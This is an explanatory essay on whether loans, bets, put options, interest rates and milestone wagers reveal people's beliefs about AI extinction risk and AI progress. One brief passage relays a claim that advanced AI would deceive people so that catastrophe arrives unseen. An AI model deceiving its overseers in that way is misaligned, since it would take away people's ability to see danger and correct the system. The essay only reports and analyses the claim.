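If taking out a loan is a way to bet on doom, critics can look at whether people who predict doom borrow, instead of whether they bet. In 2026, Caplan thought it obvious that "AI doomers" would be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years if they took their own view seriously, and he had never met one who claimed to be doing so.

People who take the risk of extinction seriously may still have little reason to borrow against it. Suppose someone expects to spend equal amounts in the four years before a possible catastrophe and the four years after it, gets the same benefit from each doubling of her spending, and can take a loan that costs 20% in total. If she gives catastrophe a 20% chance, she should borrow only about 2% of four years' spending, because she expects to survive and the hardship of repaying a larger loan would outweigh the pleasure of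 spending it. At 50% she should borrow about 22%, and at 90% about 67%.

Caplan's remark, like Matt Ball's complaint, applies mainly to people who are nearly certain of doom within a few years. Even they might not need to borrow. A commenter on Econlib (2012) pointed out that a believer with savings could plan to spend them all by the last day, and would need long-term debt only to spend more than that.

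Heavy borrowing would be ambiguous too, because a person who expects AI to make everyone rich also has little reason to fear a debt due in 2030. *Loans are bets on doom* treats extinction and a future so rich that nobody cares about money as much the same for this purpose. Under the 2017 terms, Caplan would win in that rich future because humans would still be alive, but $200 would hardly matter to either bettor. Accepting such a bet therefore doesn't show whether someone dreads AI or expects it to end scarcity.

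### Spending the money and paying it back

Money is useful to the party worried about extinction only if somebody spends it before extinction happens. Stein-Perlman complained that people who consider these bets look at how much money they hold instead of how much they get to use. This is a serious problem for anyone who sets money aside to repay the debt, because they can't spend that money in the meantime.

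At 5% interest, someone in Colbourn's position would have to set aside about 16,700 euros in 2024 to be sure of having 20,000 in January 2028. That is about 6,700 euros more than the 10,000 he would receive from Grilo. His savings would cover the debt if humanity survived, but he would have 6,700 euros less to use in the meantime whether or not humanity died out in 2027. He loses either way, so the break-even formula applies only to someone who repays out of future income or out of savings he would have kept anyway. Stein-Perlman concluded that no beliefs made the bet rational for Colbourn, though he had allowed exceptions for people who planned to spend everything before the debt fell due or who expected very high investment returns.

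Colbourn's defence rests partly on that last exception. He said he gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years, so he meant to keep about half of his money for the long term. He also hoped that his start-up shares and cryptocurrency would more than double in value if humanity survived. Grilo's money let him fund PauseAI immediately without selling these investments. But if they doubled in value after inflation by January 2028, the bet would pay for itself even if the risk of extinction were zero. Given those expectations, his acceptance of the bet shows confidence in his portfolio but doesn't set a lower limit on his probability of doom.

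The doubter has the opposite worry, that the worried party will spend the money and may have nothing left to repay it with. A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* observed that Alice, expecting the end, will have spent everything by the date she predicted. Bob's counterparty risk (the chance that Alice won't pay) therefore grows with the strength of her belief. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post similarly suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a debtor depended on how devoted he was to his thesis. A careful doubter would rather bet with someone who is only moderately worried.

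Sasha, a reader of Grilo's post, went further, arguing that if Colbourn thought the world was almost certainly doomed and that money could help save it, he ought to spend everything on saving it and deal with the damage to his reputation in the unlikely event that he survived. Sasha thought it would be irrational for anyone to accept such a bet with him in good faith. Colbourn replied that he put the probability of doom at about 60%. He wrote that he would reject that reasoning even at 90%, because people who burn common resources for short-term gain were causing the danger.

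Colbourn's temptation to default depends on how dangerous things seem to him when the money falls due. Grilo expected the world to look about as risky in 2027 as it had in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more worried and would pay. But Colbourn may be alive in January 2028 and more frightened than ever. The bet, unlike a bank loan, would then leave it to his conscience whether to keep his word to Grilo or give the 20,000 euros to a campaign that he believes might save everyone.

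Grilo and Colbourn considered several kinds of security. Colbourn owned a house he could offer as collateral, but somebody who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. An escrow agent, who holds the money for both sides, would have to be trustworthy and would tie the money up. An automatic contract in cryptocurrency would need far more collateral than the debt, to cover a fall in prices. Grilo relied instead on what he knew of Colbourn, and Colbourn relied on his reputation, which he said he valued at more than the amounts he was betting. Both signed informally. Grilo expected to get 90% of the benefit he would have had if payment were certain.

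The difficulty of enforcing repayment seems to have limited these bets more than any shortage of doubters. Colbourn had offered to bet up to $250,000. Several readers of Grilo's post said they would like to take the doubter's side, one of them for sums up to six figures, while another would consider $1,000 to $10,000 only with security such as a building. The gift deed was an attempt to solve this problem by turning the bet into a donation by one side and a conditional promise by the other. The template that bruce published for others to copy came with a warning that a court might not enforce it. Splitting the repayment also helps the doubter, who recovers some of the money early and can see whether the other side is keeping its promise.

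### Paying for attention

Colbourn told Grilo's readers that his major motivation for betting was signalling, by which he meant backing his stated views with money. Elsewhere in the same discussion, he said his main reason was to reduce the likelihood of doom. He hoped the bet would do this by persuading others to take the danger seriously, and he would count even one convert as a win. He would have preferred to bet against an enthusiast for faster AI, because beating a fellow donor to good causes would be weaker publicity.

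Two commenters objected. One thought it slightly bad for people to present a bet as a test of belief when they expected to lose money on it and hoped that publicity for their cause would make up for the loss. The other agreed that this makes bets worse evidence of what people believe. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, since he saw a 50% chance that he would never have to repay and hoped his investments would do well.

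The commenters are right that publicity weakens the bet as evidence of belief. At 5% interest, a person who saw no risk would lose about 6,700 euros in today's money by taking Colbourn's side of the 2024 bet. If the publicity were worth 3,000 euros to him, the break-even probability of extinction would fall from 40% to about 22%, and at 6,700 euros it would fall to zero. The benefit to PauseAI adds to the reward. Colbourn said that $10,000 given to PauseAI in 2024 would do much more good than $19,000 at the end of 2027, so by his own valuation the bet was nearly worthwhile even if he was certain to repay.

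The 2024 bet is still reasonable evidence that Colbourn is sincerely worried, as a large donation would be, because hardly anyone would value money for PauseAI so highly without believing that AI was dangerous and that time was short. But it is poor evidence that his probability of extinction by the end of 2027 was 50% rather than 15%, because someone at 15% who cared as much about a pause might have signed the same agreement. Grilo's side is just as hard to interpret, because he was converting a gift to one cause into a larger gift to another. He calculated that the profit would improve about 71,500 years of chicken life.

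The bets with Caplan are weaker evidence because so little money was at stake. At 2% interest, pretending to expect extinction would have cost Yudkowsky about $55 in 2017 and Colbourn about $215 in 2026. One reader mocked the 2017 bet for using trivial sums to signal sincerity about the weightiest matters of the day. Caplan announced both bets publicly, and the attention could easily have been worth more than these amounts to either man. The same is true for Caplan, who can point to the bet whenever the subject comes up.

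### What survival would show

Most people expect humanity to be here in January 2028, and so expect Grilo to win. His victory would be only weak evidence against Colbourn's forecast. Colbourn gave extinction a 50% chance by then, so survival had a probability of one half on his view and was practically certain on Grilo's. Survival would therefore shift the odds between the two views by two to one in Grilo's favour. An observer who began by thinking them equally credible would end up giving Colbourn's view a one-third chance of being right. One who began at four to one in Colbourn's favour would still favour him by two to one.

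Survival shifts the odds against a forecaster by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the probability they gave to catastrophe. The factor is about 1.1 for a forecast of 10% and 10 for a forecast of 90%. When May 21, 2011 passed without a Rapture, the factor was about 70 for a follower of Camping who had been 98.6% sure of it. Yudkowsky attached no probability to his bet. If he thought extinction by 2030 was 35% likely, which is the break-even probability at 2% interest, survival would shift the odds against him by a factor of only about 1.5.

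Adding up several bets doesn't strengthen the result. Grilo's agreement and the second instalment of bruce's both depend on whether people are alive around the start of 2028, so an observer who has accounted for one learns nothing more about extinction from the other. The public record of bets on outright extinction can also only show wins for the doubters, because nobody would be alive to record a win for the worried party. The 2025 agreement is an exception, because up to a billion people could be left to record that Colbourn no longer owed the second instalment.

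Survival would also leave it unclear which part of Colbourn's view was wrong, because Grilo collects the same 20,000 euros whether Colbourn misjudged when general AI would arrive or what it would do. If it has not arrived by 2028, he was wrong about the timing, but his 90% chance of doom after its arrival remains untested. If it has arrived and everyone is still alive some years later, the 90% estimate looks much less plausible.

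An older and much smaller bet separates the two claims. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post, entirelyuseless, reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky must pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human aims and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, he can expect to profit if he thinks that combination is less than 1% likely. An ordinary loan can't replace this bet, because a bank would want its money back even if nobody ever built such an AI. The bet also tests Yudkowsky's central claim without tying it to a date. However, the two sides could argue for years about whether a given AI was aligned, and the bet will never be settled if superintelligence doesn't come. Yudkowsky also had only $10 to gain, which gave him little reason to think hard about whether the probability was 1% or 5%.

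## The challenge to short the market

Tyler Cowen argues that people who expect an AI catastrophe should hold investments that gain when things start to go wrong. Taking up his challenge doesn't require a willing opponent or trust that a debtor will pay.

Short selling is the classic way to profit from a falling price. An investor borrows a share, sells it, and later buys another to return to the lender. Someone who sells at $100 and buys at $60 makes $40, less the lender's fee. If the price instead rises to $300, the investor loses $200, and the possible loss has no limit. Brokers demand more collateral as the loss grows, and close the position if the investor can't provide it. A put option is safer because its owner can lose only what it cost. It gives the owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date.

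The writer Tom Chivers expected AI to boost the economy enormously but saw some risk that it would kill everyone. He thought that betting on a fall in the market would be a terrible idea if the economy boomed and pointless if everyone died. Cowen replied on Marginal Revolution in August 2026 that many of the bad scenarios, perhaps most, include a period of alarm in which puts would pay off before everyone died. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay out only after a large fall, and keeping everything else in investments that gain when prices rise. He gave little weight to the shares that worried people own, because shares earn a normal return even for someone who is wrong about AI, and wrote that only bets on a fall "reveal your true soul".

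### A doom that nobody sees coming

Some people worried about AI answer that there will be no period of alarm. At a 2024 conference in Berkeley, several told Cowen that the end would come as a complete surprise because advanced AI would be good at deception. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument*, he replied that this amounted to predicting that their own ideas would spread no further, since markets would fall at least partly in advance if events or further thought persuaded even a few more investors. He asked why anyone should hold the view now if twenty more years of evidence won't persuade anyone else.

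The challenge to short the market is awkward for people who campaign for a pause in AI development, because they presumably hope to change minds, and a short would pay off if the investors they persuaded sold their shares. But investors could come to fear extinction without selling. Suppose an investor thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of making companies far more profitable. She may well buy more shares, because they will matter to her only if she survives, and in that case she expects companies to prosper.

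Andrews and Farboodi (2025) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the outcomes where money still has value. Extinction makes shares and bonds equally worthless, so fearing it gives investors no reason to swap one for the other. Share prices would fall in advance if investors expected a lesser disaster first, such as a war, a financial crisis or a ban on profitable AI systems. Cowen's argument therefore works against people who expect such disasters, but not against those who expect a boom followed by sudden extinction.

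### Two paths to the same catastrophe

Suppose AI kills everyone at the end of year four, and share prices either crash in year two or rise until the end. One investor sells short 100 shares at $100. Another follows Cowen's advice and spends $5,000 each year on one-year puts, which let her sell shares at 30% below their price on the day she buys the puts. Assume each put costs 2% of that day's share price. The table shows each investor's running total.

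| End of year | Crash path: share price | Short seller | Put buyer | Boom path: share price | Short seller | Put buyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $120 | −$2,000 | −$5,000 | $140 | −$4,000 | −$5,000 |
| 2 | $60 | +$4,000 | +$40,000 | $200 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| 3 | $50 | +$5,000 | +$35,000 | $300 | −$20,000 | −$15,000 |

The two investors' forecast of the catastrophe is equally good on both paths. On the crash path, both are ahead by the end of year two and have two years left to spend the money. On the boom path, both lose money every year, and a short seller with only $10,000 of collateral would be out of the market by the end of year two.

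The puts in this example return ten times their cost if the share price halves within the year. Someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction within ten years puts the risk at about 2% a year. If half of such catastrophes would follow a crash of this size, AI adds about one percentage point to the yearly chance of a payout, or about 10 cents of value per dollar spent on puts. To break even, the buyer would need the other 90 cents to come from ordinary crashes, and sellers of crash protection usually charge more than it pays out on average. One fund of volatility futures, which gain value when markets panic, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. For someone who sees a 90% chance of extinction within five years, the same assumptions make each dollar of puts worth about $1.80 from AI risk alone, so not buying any is harder to justify.

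Cowen also argued that if markets price long-term risks badly, as some complain, that is all the more reason to buy puts. But a one-year put covers only one year of a long-term risk, so its owner has to keep buying new ones until the crash comes.

Many people who worry about AI have invested for a boom. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, a September reply to Cowen, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) recalls that people worried about AI safety mostly gave him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Some recommended call options that pay only if the whole stock market rises sharply. He points out that the worried and the enthusiasts both expect AI to transform the economy, and that the opposite view for an investor is that AI is a bubble. Cowen is right that holding an ordinary share fund is weak evidence of belief, but those call options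 expire worthless if the boom doesn't come. Buying them is a costly signal that someone expects rapid progress in AI, though not that they expect it to be dangerous.

### Why fear should raise interest rates

The prospect of extinction gives people no reason to prefer bonds to shares, but it does give them a reason to save less. In January 2023, in an online essay that later became an academic paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that this should show up in real interest rates. People who expect to be dead soon have no use for savings, and people who expect to be very rich soon have little need of them. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses this as

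r = ρ + θg.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and θ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and AI-driven growth of 30% gives 31%. Extinction risk raises ρ, so a 5% annual risk would lift the 3% rate to about 8%.

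Actual rates were far below these levels. The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in autumn 2021 the United Kingdom had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Investors might be right that neither explosive growth nor extinction was likely in the next 30 to 50 years, or they might be badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising.

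Chow and colleagues drew their evidence on growth from four countries, where higher real interest rates had tended to precede faster growth. They found almost no direct evidence on extinction, so they looked at how individuals respond to their own risk of death. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. They also noted that expecting a disaster with survivors may lower interest rates, because people save more to protect themselves. A fear that AI will wreck the economy could therefore have the opposite effect on rates from a fear that it will kill everyone.

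Even if the theory is correct, interest rates are poor at detecting moderate fears. If all investors saw a 10% chance of extinction within thirty years, the 30-year real rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point. A 50% chance within ten years would add about seven points to the ten-year rate. Low rates were therefore good evidence that few investors saw extinction as that likely and that near, but they could hardly rule out the more moderate fear.

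### Nobody to collect the profit

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the essay conflated two ideas. Someone who learns from a perfectly reliable source that everyone will die in 2030 should stop saving for retirement, but shouldn't necessarily expect to profit by betting on higher interest rates. The bet pays only if other investors come to share the belief while there is still time to spend the winnings. Traders normally act early on what they know because they expect everyone to agree once the event has happened. After extinction nobody is left to agree, so a bond trader who bets on doom risks being fired over a wrong prediction with no prospect of profiting from a correct one.

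A few well-informed people also could not move interest rates by spending their own savings. The world's assets are worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, so tens of millions of people would probably have to save less before rates changed noticeably. If so, interest rates reflect the beliefs of ordinary well-off savers about AI more than those of the best-informed investors.

The objection is convincing if the end is sudden, but weaker if AI first speeds up growth or causes disasters that most people survive. In either case, interest rates could rise years before the end, and traders who had bet on the rise could collect. A worried person can also profit without convincing anyone else by taking out a long-term loan, but only for as much as lenders allow.

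### Real rates in 2026

Long-term real rates have since risen a good deal. *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026) reports that the US government sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds in August at the highest real yield in nearly 25 years. *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the ten-year figure for December 2. Betting against long-term real bonds at the end of 2022 would have paid well. A 30-year bond with a single inflation-adjusted payment at maturity would have lost roughly a quarter of its real value by September 2026, when *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) put the 30-year real yield at about 2.95%.

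Economists and investors disagree about why rates have risen. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) blames the US budget deficit, based on national saving and investment figures. Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may be expecting an AI productivity boom, according to the Reuters report *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026). AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise rates whatever lenders believe about the future. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, Horwich (2026) thinks lower housing investment is offsetting this pressure for now.

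Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tested some of these explanations. They studied estimates of the real interest rate that investors expect in the long run, which have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, and added up the changes over three-day periods around releases of major AI models. If excitement or fear about AI were pushing rates up, the total should have been positive, but the estimates fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and they call the rest a puzzle.

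Andrews and Farboodi also found that long-term yields fell around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In the simplest version of the theory, these falls mean that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth or made investors think extinction and limitless abundance were less likely. It would be odd if impressive new models had reassured investors in this way. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, that faster growth would make US government debt safer and so more attractive. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield also fell during a scare about AI, dropping by 0.09 points on October 15 despite unexpectedly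 high inflation figures.

So the profit from betting on higher rates after 2022 doesn't show that the bettors were right about AI. With the figures above, the Ramsey rule also gives a real rate of about 3% for ordinary growth of 2% and no risk of extinction. Investors as a group still don't seem to expect explosive growth or extinction within a few years. Economists disagree about whether alarm about AI would raise or lower interest rates, so people who are worried about AI have a respectable reason not to bet on rates.

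### Betting on protective policy

In 2026 Simon Lermen, who works on AI safety, suggested that worried people bet on events that would make survival more likely. His examples included a US moratorium on new data centres, an agreement between the United States and China on the most advanced AI, and a federal AI safety law. If such a policy passes, the bettor wins money that she will probably live to spend, and if none does, she loses money in a future where she expects to die sooner. Her opponent only needs an opinion about whether the policy will pass, not about extinction.

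Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and pays $1 if a moratorium passes by 2030. An ordinary buyer breaks even if the moratorium has a 10% chance of passing. A worried buyer thinks she has a 90% chance of living to use the money if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If she counts money only when she lives to use it, and p is the probability she gives to the moratorium, she breaks even when p × 0.9 × 90 cents equals (1 − p) × 0.5 × 10 cents, so p is about 6%. She can therefore gain by buying at a price that an ordinary buyer with the same estimate of p should refuse.

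Readers raised several objections:

- Someone who wants money in order to reduce the danger may need it most when a policy narrowly fails, and least when an excellent policy has already passed. It isn't obvious which side that person should take. Lermen replied that he mainly meant money for the bettor's own use.
- A good policy might lead to safe superintelligence and such abundance that winnings hardly matter.
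- A $100 bet on a moratorium ties up money that could have supported the campaign for one, and offers $100 to anyone who can block it.
- If worried people buy at prices above their own probability, the market becomes a less accurate forecast of the policy.

The first objection matters less for someone who wants to live and spend the money. The third is serious for large bets but trivial for a $100 stake in a national policy fight. The purchase is also ambiguous as evidence of sincerity, because a person who buys at 10 cents may fear extinction or may just think a moratorium is 15% likely. It would be better evidence if she had already published an estimate of 7%, though critics could still say she was paying to make her cause look popular.

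A moratorium would probably also reduce the value of AI companies. Someone who thinks a moratorium is more likely than other investors think could short AI shares and, if right, profit while money is still useful. That would meet Cowen's demand for a bet on falling prices, but the bet would be on a political outcome rather than on a catastrophe.

### What a missing position shows

Not having puts is evidence of insincerity only if sincere people would usually have them. Suppose 60% of sincerely worried people would buy puts and only 5% of pretenders would. Finding that someone has none would then multiply the odds of pretence by 2.4. If the figures were 5% and 2%, the odds would barely change, rising by a factor of 1.03. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because most people don't trade options and many worried people expect a boom before any catastrophe.

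Cowen's challenge is fair to a wealthy, experienced investor who says that catastrophe is very likely within five years and expects visible disasters first. If that investor owns no put options, their investments don't match their stated beliefs, though they may have failed to think through the finances rather than been dishonest. Even if Cowen is right that worried people privately doubt their own warnings, those doubts are poor evidence about what AI will do.

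Buying the puts wouldn't be strong evidence that a person thinks AI may kill everyone, either. Someone who thinks AI is an overpriced fad has at least as much reason to buy them and would pay the same price.

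## Bets on AI milestones

Two people who disagree about AI can avoid the ambiguity of a put option by betting on a named event, such as an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics. Both usually expect to be alive when the bet ends, so neither has to pay in advance.

### Long odds

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks the bet covers. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks.

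Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so he breaks even if AI has about a 91% chance (20,000/22,000) of doing the eight tasks. If money is the only motive, his estimate of that chance is at least 91%, while Marcus's could be anywhere from zero to 91%. Even if Marcus thought the chance was 90%, he would expect to gain $200.

The terms state that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and rightly advise readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, Marcus's side had an expected gain of about $16,000. One reader of the announcement expected AI to be much smarter than the average human by 2027 and still thought Marcus had got a good deal, since hardly any humans can write a Pulitzer-winning book.

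The stakes are also smaller than they look. Both men promised to give away their own sum whoever wins, and the winner chooses where his own money goes. Brundage will be $20,000 poorer either way, so he is risking only the choice of charity. If he thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does four-fifths as much good as a dollar given to his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000. Marcus's stake shrinks in the same way, so the 91% still holds, but pretending to be confident loses less money. Someone in Brundage's position who privately gave AI a 70% chance would expect to lose $4,600 on the simple version of the bet and about $920 with the pledge. The publicity could easily be worth that much. But Brundage could have had much the same publicity at 3 to 1, so his choice of 10 to 1 is still decent evidence that he was very confident.

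### The ten tasks in late 2026

Marcus (2026) wrote in September, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that AI appeared to have solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. He is a party to the bet, which a panel of judges will decide. The judges can count a task as done if AI could do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built the system.

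Four of the tasks are ones ordinary adults can do. An AI must follow an unfamiliar film well enough to know when to laugh, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions, and learn almost any new video game within hours. The dispute over the first three will probably be about reliability, since Marcus still complains that machines make things up and the terms set no acceptable error rate. The video-game task looks harder. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI struggled to learn from experience, which is close to the skill the video-game task requires.

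Two tasks call for professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without citing invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Length is no longer the obstacle in the coding task. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The models produced 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof, according to Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Ordinary software has no such automatic check for every mistake, so the judges could still have trouble deciding whether code is "bug-free".

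The last four tasks are at the limit of human ability. One is to translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check. A later clarification requires an AI to succeed on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The Riemann proof suggests that this is achievable. Another task is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" discoveries with little or no human involvement. The Riemann proof is surely important enough, but the judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science here and how much Alpöge contributed.

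The other two are to write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays. AI has shown fewer signs of progress on these. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of earlier predictions, judged that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure as good as an admired human-written one.

Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must do all of the other eight, including the video game and the Nobel-level discovery. Marcus could win even if AI does seven of the ten, so a win for him would not necessarily support scepticism about AI.

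### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance of a win at the 2022 to 2025 contests at 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure, which would earn Yudkowsky more credit if he was right, and later said he was treating the forecast as a flat 16%. They staked only their credit as forecasters, not money.

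In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced that their systems had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that the company's model worked under the students' rules, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet. According to a comment on his post, Christiano confirmed the result.

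Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result shifts the odds between them by two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who began by trusting them equally should now give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. The shift is no larger because Yudkowsky also thought gold unlikely. For a forecaster who had said 80%, the shift against Christiano would have been ten to one. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one.

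Even two to one may be too large an update. Christiano at first suggested doubling Yudkowsky's weight if he won. He then moved the remark to a footnote, adding that neither man had thought carefully about the question and that it would be reasonable not to update much. One reader would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%.

Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth. He explained that gold was likelier because four contests gave machines four chances at an easy set. None of the 2025 systems solved the sixth problem. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged that the five they did solve were no harder than problems AI could already handle, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano lost on the medal, but the 2025 contest gave little reason to doubt his view of the hardest problems.

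### Seven milestones from 2022

In April 2022 an online post claimed a better than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, thought this was greatly overstated and listed seven milestones:

- more than 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects
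- more than 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems
- more than 80% on a set of competition-level programming problems
- a gold medal at the Olympiad
- a training run costing $1 billion, or using an equally extreme amount of computation
- a robot that can load and empty a dishwasher at roughly human speed without breaking anything
- a Tesla that makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

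Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both studied trends in AI, offered even odds that at most one of these would happen by January 2026. They also offered a bet on the same outcome by January 2030, in which the other side had to risk three dollars to win one.

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 at even odds on the earlier date. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the later one, which made sense only if he thought there was at least a 75% chance that two or more milestones would be met by then. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning that bet to break even, and Barnett said he expected to lose it.

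Some readers complained that the offer didn't address the original claim. Someone who put the danger at 30% could agree with the post and still refuse a bet that made sense only at a probability of 50% or 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of general AI, so that person should think them much more likely than 30%. His reply was reasonable for the tests of mathematics and coding, but other readers said that an AI might take over the world before it could wash dishes.

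Barnett lost confidence within months. After a breakthrough on the MATH benchmark, he downloaded the problems and found that many were routine exercises. The previous record of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small and outdated model. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, and both paid years before the deadlines. In a retrospective, Barnett found poor reasoning behind almost all of the milestones and still defended only the dishwasher milestone.

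That is good evidence that he was sincere and that he had chosen his tests carelessly. It is less clear what the loss implied about the future. Barnett moved his estimate for AI doing very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his estimate for AI radically transforming human life from about 2070 to 2047. One reader told him to accept the short timelines he had bet against. Barnett answered that there was a large gap between doing well on benchmarks and changing the economy. He had said the same when he made the bets, so he didn't invent the argument after losing.

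### Exams and research papers

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on fast AI progress, against Bryan Caplan. ChatGPT had just got a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan thought that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver. Caplan's *AI Bet!* gives the terms. By the end of January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice. If it gets an A on at least five, Barnett wins $500, and otherwise Caplan does. Barnett paid his $500 in advance. Caplan grades the exams, and Barnett can appeal to Alex Tabarrok.

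Three months later GPT-4 took the same midterm. *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year or a B in three years. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, he then tested it on a new exam for a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it got the top score.

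Caplan stood to lose a perfect betting record, according to the headline of The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (April 2023). He admitted that relying on base rates had failed but didn't concede, because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. The terms let the bet run until 2029, so a count of settled bets could omit this probable loss for almost six years.

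A reader of the original announcement had spotted the weakness in Caplan's method. Someone who always bets against new technologies will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every one that transforms the world. A long winning streak from this strategy is evidence of good judgement about ordinary cases, but much weaker evidence about AI, because the dispute is over whether AI is the exception.

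In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet Besiroglu $750 to $250 that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. At those stakes, Litt would expect to lose money unless he was at least 75% sure of winning. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI must work without detailed mathematical guidance and use no more than $100,000 of computing per paper, and Litt is the judge. Litt later conceded the bet, although he had not yet lost it.

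In February 2026, Daniel Litt wrote that he now expected to lose his bet (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). He conceded in August, soon after OpenAI announced new results on several long-standing problems. He told Be Giant that no AI had yet met the terms but that he expected one to do so very soon (*Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*). The Riemann proof, a result in number theory, came three months later.

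Litt lost the bet because he misjudged both the speed of AI progress and the form it would take. He explained that he had assumed an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, because a human with that ability would have a whole set of skills. The models turned out to be superhuman at some things but to lack many human skills, and they were producing top-quality work in only a small part of mathematics.

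### Growth, upheaval and a crash

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, agreed to pay him $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. Karnofsky wins after either a boom or a disaster, so his accepting the bet isn't evidence that he fears AI. If the disaster kills either man, the bet will still have an official winner, but nobody will owe money.

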